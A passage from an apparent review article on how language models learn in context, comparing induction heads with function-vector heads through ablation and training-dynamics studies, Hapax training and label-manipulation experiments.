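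The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. This overlap is not very informative for the smallest models, since 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is a single head. Percentiles are more informative. In most models, the typical FV head was around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the typical induction head was around the same percentile for FV score. FV heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

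Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, at first choosing them in order of score. Removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads. The difference between removing FV heads and removing induction heads shrank as they removed more heads, perhaps because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

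They repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of FV heads when ablating induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when ablating FV heads. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds mattered about equally in Pythia 70M, and the gap widened as the models grew.

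The token-loss difference gave a different ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered it more than removing FV heads did, as measured on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. But below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had noticeably more effect than removing random heads. The advantage of induction heads also shrank with model size, while the advantage of FV heads on few-shot accuracy grew. If both trends continued, FV heads might matter more on both measures in a large enough model, but the largest model tested had seven billion parameters.

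In training snapshots of the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and strong FV heads around step 16,000. FV scores then kept rising until the end of training. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no FV heads that later became induction heads.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" offers two possible explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function vector (FV) heads, which training replaces with a more effective mechanism. This fits the finding that induction heads turn into FV heads during training but not the reverse, although some FV heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, FV heads may combine induction with another function, and their induction scores may fall as that function develops. FV heads with little induction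 behaviour should then be less important, but removing them still reduced performance considerably.

Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before strong FV heads did. The ablations used fully trained models, so they don't rule out that induction heads supported few-shot learning early in training.

### Replications and complications

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion on their standard, looped and grown models at the three-billion-parameter scale. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. FV heads also emerged later than induction heads. The main pattern therefore holds beyond the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, at least under their protocol.

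The importance of induction heads depends on architecture, even when the definition of in-context learning, the training data and the nominal depth are the same. When Kapl and colleagues ablated larger shares of heads, removing induction heads harmed few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

They also measured the damage at each position of a 4,096-token context, with 9% of heads ablated. Apart from the first few tokens, removing FV heads did more damage early in the text than removing induction heads. The damage from removing FV heads then stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing.

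This explains how the token-loss difference can favour induction heads. Suppose that a model has a loss of 2.40 nats at the 50th token and 2.00 at the 500th. With invented figures for the two ablations:

| | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| FV heads removed | 2.50 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 2.42 | 2.08 | 0.34 |

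Removing FV heads can raise the loss more than removing induction heads at both positions, but the increase cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. Something similar happened in the standard model, where FV heads remained more important than induction heads for predicting later tokens, but induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than FV heads for predicting the later tokens too.

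Even within the falling-loss definition, the ranking of heads depends on whether the experimenter measures the later losses or the difference between early and late losses.

Another way to test the role of induction heads is to strengthen them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short runs of random tokens that were immediately repeated. This reliably increased induction activity but brought no consistent few-shot gain. Across 14 standard benchmarks, the best mixture at one billion parameters averaged 24.3, against 24.2 for ordinary text alone. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues, the model trained only on ordinary text did best.

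Yet when Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, few-shot performance fell more than when they removed random heads, and the largest relative drop was in the models trained only on ordinary text. They conclude that extra training on copying spreads induction over more heads without making it more useful. A high induction score is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the head. They selected heads by induction score, so FV heads with high induction scores could account for some of the drop.

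Other few-shot tasks depend on heads that belong to neither group as Yin and Steinhardt define them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, with examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5". Given 16 examples, the model followed the new rule on 86% of queries. When six heads were ablated, it gave the ordinary sum every time. These heads work similarly to induction heads, but they carry the function "add one" rather than a token. None of them are among the FV heads that Todd and colleagues' method identifies.

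This result limits the claim that FV heads drive few-shot learning. FV scores are averages over mostly familiar tasks, so a head that matters only for an unusual rule may score low.

FV heads may also perform a kind of induction. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Yang and others found in a 2025 study that FV heads carry out induction over abstract variables, and called them symbolic induction heads. For example, such a head would follow the pattern ABA in both "cat dog cat" and "pen cup pen", even though the words differ. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* itself distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens.

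*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the two kinds of head from Yang and others, and tests the connection in Gemma 2 2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. If the vector replaces the output of symbolic induction heads, disabling those heads should not lower accuracy. Disabling seven of them made no difference on ABB but cut accuracy on ABA to 65%, so the vector replaced their output fully for ABB but only partly for ABA.

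If this account is right, part of the dispute is about what "induction head" means. The fuzzy rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 is close to induction over abstract variables. Evidence that FV heads drive few-shot learning would then count against literal copying as the mechanism, but not against induction in this wider sense.

### How much the definition explains

Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues mostly because the two papers define in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 ablations measured the token-loss difference, and on that measure Yin and Steinhardt also found induction heads more important than FV heads in their larger models. Their few-shot result contradicts only a claim about few-shot learning, which the 2022 ablations did not test.

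The results from small models are harder to reconcile. Olsson and colleagues' strongest causal evidence comes from models of up to six layers, while Yin and Steinhardt found no clear effect of induction heads below 160 million parameters. Both used the same measure, so the definition can't explain the difference. The absence of MLP layers in the clearest 2022 cases may explain some of it. The exclusion of overlapping heads may also contribute, since it matters a great deal in a model with only 48 heads.

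Crosbie and Shutova also measured performance with examples in the prompt, so their conflict with Yin and Steinhardt doesn't come from using falling loss as the measure. The two papers' raw results differ less than their conclusions. When Yin and Steinhardt didn't exclude FV heads, they also found that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude FV heads, so their top 1% of induction heads may include several that are also FV heads. This overlap would plausibly explain the different conclusions, but it can't be determined from Crosbie and Shutova's results because they didn't compute FV scores for their two models.

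One experiment seems to favour induction itself. It blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones, rather than disabling whole heads. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced ten-shot accuracy on the repetition task from 91.3% to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually reduced accuracy slightly more than removal did.

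However, the last token of each prompt is a colon, and the labels are the tokens that followed earlier colons. Blocking the induction pattern therefore prevents the head from reading the labels when the model has to answer. FV heads also attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples, so the same block would disable them. The experiment shows that the heads need to read the labels, but not whether they copy a label or build a representation of the task.

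The choice of tasks probably matters at least as much as the overlap. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a head that literally matches the final colon would promote "Athens" and "Beijing", both wrong. When the examples are labelled "Foo" or "Bar", the same head promotes the two possible labels, and a fuzzier match between the query and the examples can select the right one. Copying often hurts when the answer isn't in the prompt, so a set of tasks with many capitals and translations will favour FV heads. Meaningless labels will favour induction heads because the answer can be copied from the examples.

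Accuracy averaged over a whole task can hide which ability an ablation impairs. In the repetition task, only the "Foo" sequences contain a repeated pattern, and a damaged model that always answers "Bar" would still score 50%. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports recall separately for examples with and without a pattern, which shows whether an ablation affects recognition of repetition or classification in general.

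Experimenters select FV heads for their effect on few-shot answers and induction heads for where they attend in random text, so we should expect FV heads to matter more for few-shot answers. Using separate tasks to score and evaluate heads guards against selecting heads that help with only a few tasks, but it doesn't remove the advantage FV heads get from how they are selected. A fairer comparison would also select induction heads by their causal effect, for example by how much their copying lowers the loss on repeated words in ordinary text.

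## When the ability appears in training and whether it depends on copying

Induction heads might be necessary for a model to develop few-shot accuracy even if they contribute little to it once training ends. They do form first, but what that implies depends partly on when in-context learning appears, and each definition places that at a different point in training.

In-context learning appears early and abruptly when measured by loss, because most of the token-loss difference arrives during the phase change that Olsson and colleagues described. When measured by few-shot accuracy, it has no single starting point. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tracked several tasks while training a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at repeating random tokens improved first, at the step where the loss dropped sharply, and accuracy on the other tasks improved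 later. In Yin and Steinhardt's models, few-shot accuracy began to rise early, but the FV heads behind it kept strengthening until the end of training.

Some of the contrast comes from the measures. An average over many tasks will look gradual if the tasks improve at different times, even if each one improves suddenly. Accuracy can also make smooth learning look sudden. Suppose the probability of the correct answer, "Cairo", rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 while "Athens" stays at 0.3. The model's top answer switches from wrong to right when "Cairo" passes 0.3, although nothing abrupt has happened inside the model.

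Researchers who look for a learned procedure usually train small networks on classification. In these networks, the ability tends to appear abruptly, and in some experiments it later fades.

### Sudden learning in small classifiers

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, simplified Chan and colleagues' image-label task by replacing the drawings with random vectors. Each sequence contained eight labeled items followed by a ninth to classify, with 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Reddy measured in-context learning as accuracy on items from new classes, which were paired at random with existing labels. In a second test, Reddy swapped the labels of familiar classes and counted only the swapped labels as correct.

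Accuracy on new classes rose slowly, then jumped to 100%. (Reddy included some sequences with new classes in the training data for these runs to speed up learning.) During the slow phase, the network learned only that the answer was one of the labels in the sequence. Eight of the 32 labels were in the sequence, so guessing among them raised accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. At the jump, both halves of the induction circuit appeared together. Each label began attending to the item before it, and the final item began attending to the correct label.

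Reddy explains the jump by the fact that the steps of an induction head are useful only in combination. A simplified model gives each step one parameter. β sets how strongly a label attends to the item before it, α how strongly the final item looks for a matching item, and ξ how well the classifier reads the labels it receives. With N pairs in the sequence, the attention score of the correct label is:

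y = α · e^β / (e^β + N)

If α is zero, y is zero whatever the value of β, so changing β doesn't lower the loss. Raising y doesn't lower it either until ξ is above zero. Since α, β and ξ all start at zero, only ξ can lower the loss at first. With L possible labels and N pairs in the sequence, the initial slope for ξ is (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), which is about 0.044 for 32 labels and eight pairs. This slope comes entirely from ruling out the labels that aren't in the sequence. Once ξ has grown enough, α and β grow quickly too.

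If every label appears in every sequence, then L = N and the initial slope is zero. Reddy tried this with eight labels, and only two of six runs learned the full solution. A trained network that can find the right label gains nothing by guessing among the visible ones, but learning to guess helped the induction head form. An ablation at the end of training can therefore miss a simple ability that helped a better one develop.

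Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem further to prove results about it. Their network sees N pairs of items and labels and must give the label of one of the items. The items and labels are new random vectors each time, so the network cannot memorise the pairings. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In their experiments, only three of these changes grew large, and these three correspond to the steps of an induction head.

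The output layer learned first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the sequence, and that average contains a little of the correct label, so passing it on lowers the loss slightly. The second attention layer learned next, and the first learned last. Under some further assumptions, the total time for the induction head to form grows with N², where N is the number of pairs, so doubling N makes it take about four times as long.

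Muşat and colleagues define the emergence of in-context learning as the first moment when all three numbers exceed one half, which is also their definition of having an induction head. In their setting, in-context learning therefore needs induction heads by definition. This is not a problem for a study of timing, and they check that the loss falls as the three numbers grow. But the result can't be evidence that few-shot learning in general needs induction heads, because their task always puts the answer in the prompt, so a network can solve it by matching and copying.

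### An ability that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training their image-label models after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained similar 12-layer models for up to 50 million steps. Both studies measured in-context learning by accuracy on characters with random labels of 0 and 1. In the longer runs, this accuracy rose, peaked sometime after step 500,000, and then faded. Training loss fell throughout, and accuracy from memory slowly increased.

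The fading is surprising because every training sequence contained the answer, so a model could have solved the whole task by always reading the context. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention can never match a drawing to an earlier one perfectly, because it always leaves a little weight on the wrong positions. A stored label avoids this error, so memorising eventually gives a slightly lower loss.

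Making the network deeper did not help, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one. Using more characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. Widening the network did the same, perhaps because its internal vectors then had more room for both methods. When some characters were much more common than others, roughly following the distribution of word frequencies, the peak came much later. The most reliable remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. It stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the network, but the decline returned if the penalty was too strong.

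When they replaced the drawings with clusters of token vectors taken from LLaMA language models, the ability also faded, and faded sooner. But they did not train language models, which learn from ordinary text. That text contains many rare words, which should delay any fading.

A follow-up in 2025 found that what replaced in-context learning was not pure memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in a two-layer network without MLP layers, trained on 12,800 characters. Each sequence had just two labelled drawings before the query. Four tests separated the possible strategies:

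| What the context contains | What a high score shows |
|---|---|
| The query's character, with labels reset to 0 and 1 | In-context learning |
| Neither the query's character nor its label | In-weights learning |
| The correct label, but next to a different character | Stored labels, possibly with help from the context |
| Both characters, with their usual labels swapped | Preference for the context over stored labels |

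Suppose that in training one character always has the label 24 and another always has the label 25. In the last test, the context shows the first with 25 and the second with 24, and then asks about the first. The network answered 25 early in training, following the context, but 24 late in training. At that late stage, it scored 98.7% when the correct label appeared in the context beside the wrong character, but close to chance when the correct label was missing. It was using associations stored in its weights to choose between the two labels in the context, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning.

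Whether this network lost in-context learning depends on the definition. It lost the ability to learn a new pairing from its prompt, which the strict learned-procedure definition requires. But it still needed the context to answer well, so its final strategy also counts as in-context learning under the broad definition of Lampinen and colleagues.

The second-layer heads, which had formed as induction heads, hardly changed during the switch and kept copying a label from the context to the output. The first-layer heads changed: they stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into networks from earlier in the same run, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very beginning of training. So a network can keep the second-layer heads of its induction circuit after it has stopped learning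 new pairings from its prompt.

The two strategies also helped each other develop. A network trained from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve got stuck, but it learned quickly if it was given second-layer weights from a network that had finished learning the mixed strategy. Those weights might have been left over from an earlier phase of in-context learning, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on data for the mixed strategy. Weights saved between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. If the mixed strategy had fully formed before training on ordinary sequences began, in-context learning never appeared.

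They summarise this in a small mathematical model, which in simplified form is:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × C

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the in-context and mixed strategies, and C is a penalty for using both at once. The two strategies share some of their parameters. Because the errors multiply, perfecting either strategy removes most of the loss. The constant μ is the small disadvantage that remains even when in-context learning is perfect, and it causes the slower mixed strategy to eventually replace it. If μ is zero, in-context learning appears first and stays.

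This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. To remove the imperfect matching, the researchers trained a network on sequences where the query was identical to one of the drawings in the context. In-context learning persisted, and a larger 12-layer model showed no sign of losing it during the run.

The same result may explain a disagreement with Reddy, who found no fading. Both groups measured accuracy on new pairings, so different definitions of in-context learning do not explain the disagreement. Reddy suggests that the larger networks in the 2023 study slowly memorised a finite set of training data. But the 2025 network had only two layers, like Reddy's. In most of Reddy's runs, items of the same class were nearly identical vectors, with an expected similarity of about 0.99. That is close to the exact matching that made the ability persist, though differences in training length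 could also matter.

### Training a language model without a reward for copying

In these small networks, the ability to learn a new pairing depends on an induction circuit. Few-shot ability in a language model may not depend on one, because many few-shot answers don't appear in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested this by removing the reward for copying during training and checking whether few-shot ability still developed.

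They call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but some tokens don't count towards its loss. The token at position j is left out if the pair it forms with the token before it has already occurred in the same context window:

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier position i

In "Mrs Dursley … Mrs Dursley", the second "Dursley" doesn't count, but the second "Mrs" does if the word before it differs from the word before the first "Mrs". The model still receives every token, so the text remains coherent.

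This rule penalizes copying rather than just leaving it unrewarded. At every position that counts, the pair is new, so whatever followed the previous token earlier in the text is certain to be wrong there. Şahin and colleagues found that accuracy at repeating passages of natural text fell as Hapax training went on, which is consistent with this penalty. The rule also excludes some predictions that need no copying, such as "the" in a second "of the", so a Hapax model gets less practice with common phrases.

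*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the study, compares a Hapax model with an ordinary one. Both have one billion parameters and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens with the settings used for the Pythia models. For the Hapax model, 31.7% of the tokens were excluded from the loss.

The method did suppress copying. When given 25 random tokens and then the same sequence without its last token, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at predicting the missing token. It also did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant. In the earlier version, accuracy at choosing the first of five listed words fell from 95.6% to 17.1%.

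Performance held up much better on abstractive tasks. The researchers tested 34 of them with five examples each, including eight translation tasks. The two models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and the Hapax model did better on 13 of those, compared with 13 of 21 in the earlier version of the paper. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the Hapax model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference, compared with 24 of 25 in the earlier version. In this second test, the two models also acquired their abilities at similar points in training.

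Counting tasks hides how much the results varied. The earlier version gives accuracy for each task, in per cent:

| Task | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Singular to plural | 62.0 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Capitalise a whole word | 79.1 | 62.2 | 79.1 | 62.2 |
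| Sentiment | 64.1 | 15.8 | 2.8 | 35.4 |
| News topic (AG News) | 34.5 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 7.8 |
| Person to instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Person to occupation | 18.3 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The ordinary model averaged 25.7% accuracy on the 26 abstractive tasks other than translation, and the Hapax model averaged 24.3%. Hapax was the more accurate model on more of these tasks, but its average was lower because the gaps were larger on the tasks where it did worse.

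The Hapax-trained model did worst on tasks with few possible answers. In a sentiment prompt with five examples, the correct label has usually appeared already, so a model can do fairly well by repeating labels in the proportions it sees. The ordinary model evidently did this often, since its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 2.8% when the correct label was missing from the examples. Hapax training discourages a model from repeating what followed the same token earlier, but the correct answer to a sentiment prompt is usually such a repeat.

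For the same reason, the test with excluded answers favours Hapax more than it appears to. Hapax training teaches the model to avoid repeating anything that followed an earlier colon, which is always correct when the examples never contain the answer. The 26 wins out of 28 therefore partly reflect this match between training and test.

The tasks on capitals, past tenses and plurals are better evidence because their answers seldom recur among the examples, and excluding the answer from the examples changes the scores little or not at all. The Hapax model beat the ordinary one on all of these tasks. Some of its lead may come from copying fewer wrong answers from the examples, such as "Athens" when the answer is "Cairo", but it still had to produce the right answer. This is good evidence that few-shot ability on such tasks doesn't require a model that copies well.

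### A stricter variant

Tokens that differ only by a leading space, such as "National" with and without the space, have similar vectors, so predicting them might still reward a kind of copying. The researchers therefore trained another model in which a pair also didn't count toward the loss if both of its tokens were similar to those of an earlier pair. This excluded 52.5% of the tokens. The model was 89% less accurate at random repetition than the ordinary model.

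This time few-shot ability fell more. The stricter model beat the ordinary one on only seven of 24 tasks with a significant difference, or 16 of 26 with the answer excluded. On the 26 tasks other than translation, its average accuracy was 14.1% in the earlier version's results. Accuracy fell to zero on sentiment and 34.6% on plurals, but matched the ordinary model's 29.6% on capitals. On translation into English, however, the stricter model beat both others on seven of the eight tasks. Şahin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity rule, which removes many related words within a language but leaves pairs of words from different languages in place.

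The decline could mean that few-shot ability needs a little copying, or that a model learns less when it loses more than half of its training signal. Sahin and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat the variant as a stress test. Testing a model that lost the same share of its training signal at random would help to decide between the two.

### What happens to the sudden drop in loss

During ordinary training, the token-loss difference rose suddenly, as in earlier studies. In the Hapax model it fell over time and ended below zero, so late tokens were harder to predict than early ones. By this measure, the model had no in-context learning, although it could name capitals and form past tenses from examples.

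The researchers then computed the difference only on samples where copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these samples, both models improved gradually, with no sudden rise in the ordinary model. The earlier version reported a slightly higher score for Hapax, but the revision reports no significant difference. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mainly from tokens that a model can copy, and its timing is a poor guide to when a model learns to do tasks from examples.

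### Does forming first mean being necessary?

Copying is easy to learn and helps predict a large share of tokens, so we should expect a model to learn it early whether or not anything else depends on it. Few-shot ability could appear later because it needs induction heads, or because the two develop separately at different speeds. Hapax is stronger evidence because it weakens copying and observes the effect on few-shot ability. The model learned the capital and past-tense tasks no later than usual when copying was weak, so these tasks probably don't depend on the usual sudden burst of induction heads.

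They may still need induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads at some point scored above 80% on prefix matching, the attention pattern of an induction head, compared with one in the Hapax model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the Hapax model, six worked against copying by lowering the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. But one working induction head might be enough for some later mechanism, and nobody has yet trained a comparable model without any.

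Part of the remaining pattern seems to come from the network's state before training. Models need information about the previous token for other purposes, such as assembling words from several tokens. When the researchers inserted this information into an untrained network, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads that scored highest at the end of Hapax training were among those whose scores rose.

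Hapax also leaves the wider notion of induction largely untested. Its masking rule targets repeated tokens, whereas an induction head in the fuzzy sense matches one country with another and then moves to its capital. Heads that copy whole concepts still developed under Hapax, as did FV heads, and removing FV heads still harmed abstractive tasks. The experiment, run at one model size, is evidence against literal copying as a foundation for few-shot learning. It stopped after 19,900 steps, about a seventh of the full Pythia training run, so it provides little evidence about what a fully trained model would need.

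It also does not show which route an ordinary model takes. Yin and Steinhardt found that many FV heads begin as induction heads. Hapax shows that FV heads can form when most of that early copying is missing, but where copying is rewarded, building on existing induction heads may still be the quickest way to form them. The small networks of Singh and colleagues got stuck without a suitable second layer and learned quickly once they had one, so a shared part can help a network learn an ability faster even if the network might also learn it another way.

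Removing induction heads directly has proved difficult. Şahin and colleagues first tried penalizing the prefix-matching pattern during training. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. They also tried resetting the weights of any head that scored above 0.3, but a smaller model of 160 million parameters then developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

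## Whether recognising a known task counts as learning

When Şahin and colleagues weakened copying, performance held up best on tasks such as naming capitals and forming past tenses, which language models learn from ordinary text anyway. The examples in the prompt may have done little more than indicate which familiar task to perform. Researchers disagree about whether recognising a task in this way counts as learning.

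Task recognition means using examples to identify a task already known from training, while task learning means using them to acquire an input-output rule that the model didn't know. Few-shot accuracy and loss can't distinguish the two, because both improve whether the rule came from training or from the examples. The strict form of the learned-procedure definition can, because it requires the model to get the rule from the examples.

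### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, asked whether the examples in a prompt need to be correct. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six of these. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. In one condition the examples kept their true labels, and in another the researchers drew each label at random from the possible answers, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

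For nearly all models, random labels lowered performance by 0–5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and models usually still did better with randomly labelled examples than with none. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, a model called MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice but lost nearly ten points in classification.

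Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered scores by 3–16 points in most cases. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5–16 points when the model chose a label given the input, but by at most two when it instead rated how probable the input was given each label. Examples that didn't pair inputs with labels were little or no better than no examples. So the examples mostly showed the models what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to set out a reply.

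MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 trained further to learn from examples in its prompt. It was the least affected by random labels, losing only 0.1–0.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that such training encourages a model to exploit the simplest features of the prompt and ignore which label goes with which input. Training a model on many tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that it can learn new ones.

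Min and colleagues say that whether models learn from the examples depends on how learning is defined. If it means capturing the relation between inputs and labels in the examples, their results suggest that the models do not learn new tasks. If it includes adapting to the inputs, the possible labels and the format, the models do learn. The data are the same under either definition, so this part of the dispute is purely about what the word means.

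However, a model that can already classify reviews has little to gain from correct pairs, so the small effect of wrong pairs doesn't show that it couldn't learn from pairs if it had to. The effect on individual datasets can also be larger than the average. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports significant drops on almost every dataset it analysed when the examples resembled the test input. This makes sense because the label of a similar example is a better clue to the answer, so a wrong one is more misleading.

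### Taking away the familiar labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure the two abilities separately. They define pure task recognition as prediction that depends on the inputs and the labels in the prompt but not on which label goes with which input:

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

Here x is the new input and y its label. They then compared three kinds of prompt:

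| Setting | Labels in the examples | What the setting is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The true ones | Recognition and learning together |
| Random | Drawn at random from the usual labels | Recognition |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned in every prompt | Learning |

In the abstract setting, 0 might stand for a negative review in one prompt and a positive one in the next. The prompts also contained no wording that revealed the task. The tests used 16 classification datasets and covered models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

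With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored around ten points above guessing with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, and extra examples didn't help much. In the largest models, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and with 32 it was well above the random-label score. GPT-3 and the largest OPT model needed only 16 abstract-label examples to match their accuracy with true labels.

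Pan and colleagues conclude that models of every size can recognise tasks, while task learning appears only in large models and improves with more examples. Their claim about task learning is better supported than their claim about recognition. A model that is good at learning from example pairs will also learn from wrong ones, so random labels should mislead large models more. This effect could have cancelled out an improvement in recognition as models grew, leaving accuracy with random labels flat.

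The abstract setting doesn't remove recognition either. A model that recognises film reviews and already divides them into good and bad only has to work out which of two symbols means good. With six categories, there would be 720 ways to assign the symbols, rather than two. Abstract labels worked less well on natural language inference, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because a model is less likely to sort such pairs without instructions. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be "an advanced form" of task recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the prompt back to concepts from training.

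The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during training and found that they compete. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context performance.

### Reversed labels

A harder test uses examples that contradict what the model already knows. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, labelling bad reviews "positive", and scored the model's answers against the ordinary labels. A model that follows the examples should therefore score below 50% on questions with two possible answers.

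OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% accuracy with true labels in the examples to 22.5% with every label reversed. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models' accuracy barely changed. The GPT-3 models dropped to about chance but not below it, so the examples weakened their usual associations without replacing them.

The results from OpenAI's models are weak evidence that this ability emerges with size. Wei and colleagues classed the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, as small because it behaved like the small ones, and they did not know the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, since the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and procedure. Among these too, the larger models followed reversed labels more.

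In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar". Large models lost little accuracy and small ones much more, though even small models beat chance on easier tasks such as sentiment. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance, while the largest scored well above it.

The two tests can also give different results for the same model. Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning "Foo" and "Bar" but less likely to follow reversed labels. A model that keeps to the usual meaning of "positive" may therefore still be able to learn a new mapping when it doesn't conflict with what the labels usually mean.

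Differing definitions don't explain the apparent disagreement between Min and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, because both measured accuracy with examples in the prompt. Pan and colleagues point out that most of the 2022 experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. Wei and colleagues used 16 examples per class, or 32 for a two-way question, and included much larger models. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, describe the same pattern less favourably, as greater sensitivity to noise in the context. Whether a model that follows wrong labels has learned or been misled depends on what the user wanted.

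All these size thresholds come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and later papers disagree about small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) holds that examples in the prompt are not enough to make small models reverse the meaning of familiar labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including several with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on one group of tasks. The second paper counted the reversed labels as correct and measured how much the examples improved the score, which is an easier standard to meet. A model that climbs from 20% to 50% has gained 30 points but has only reached chance on a two-way question. Neither result shows how the largest models of 2026 would behave.

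### Sharpening a guess about the task

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of why examples can help even when they teach nothing new. They suppose that each training document comes from a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography, which goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out the concept from the first few sentences. Given a prompt, it does the same:

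p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts. More examples concentrate p(concept | prompt) on the right one.

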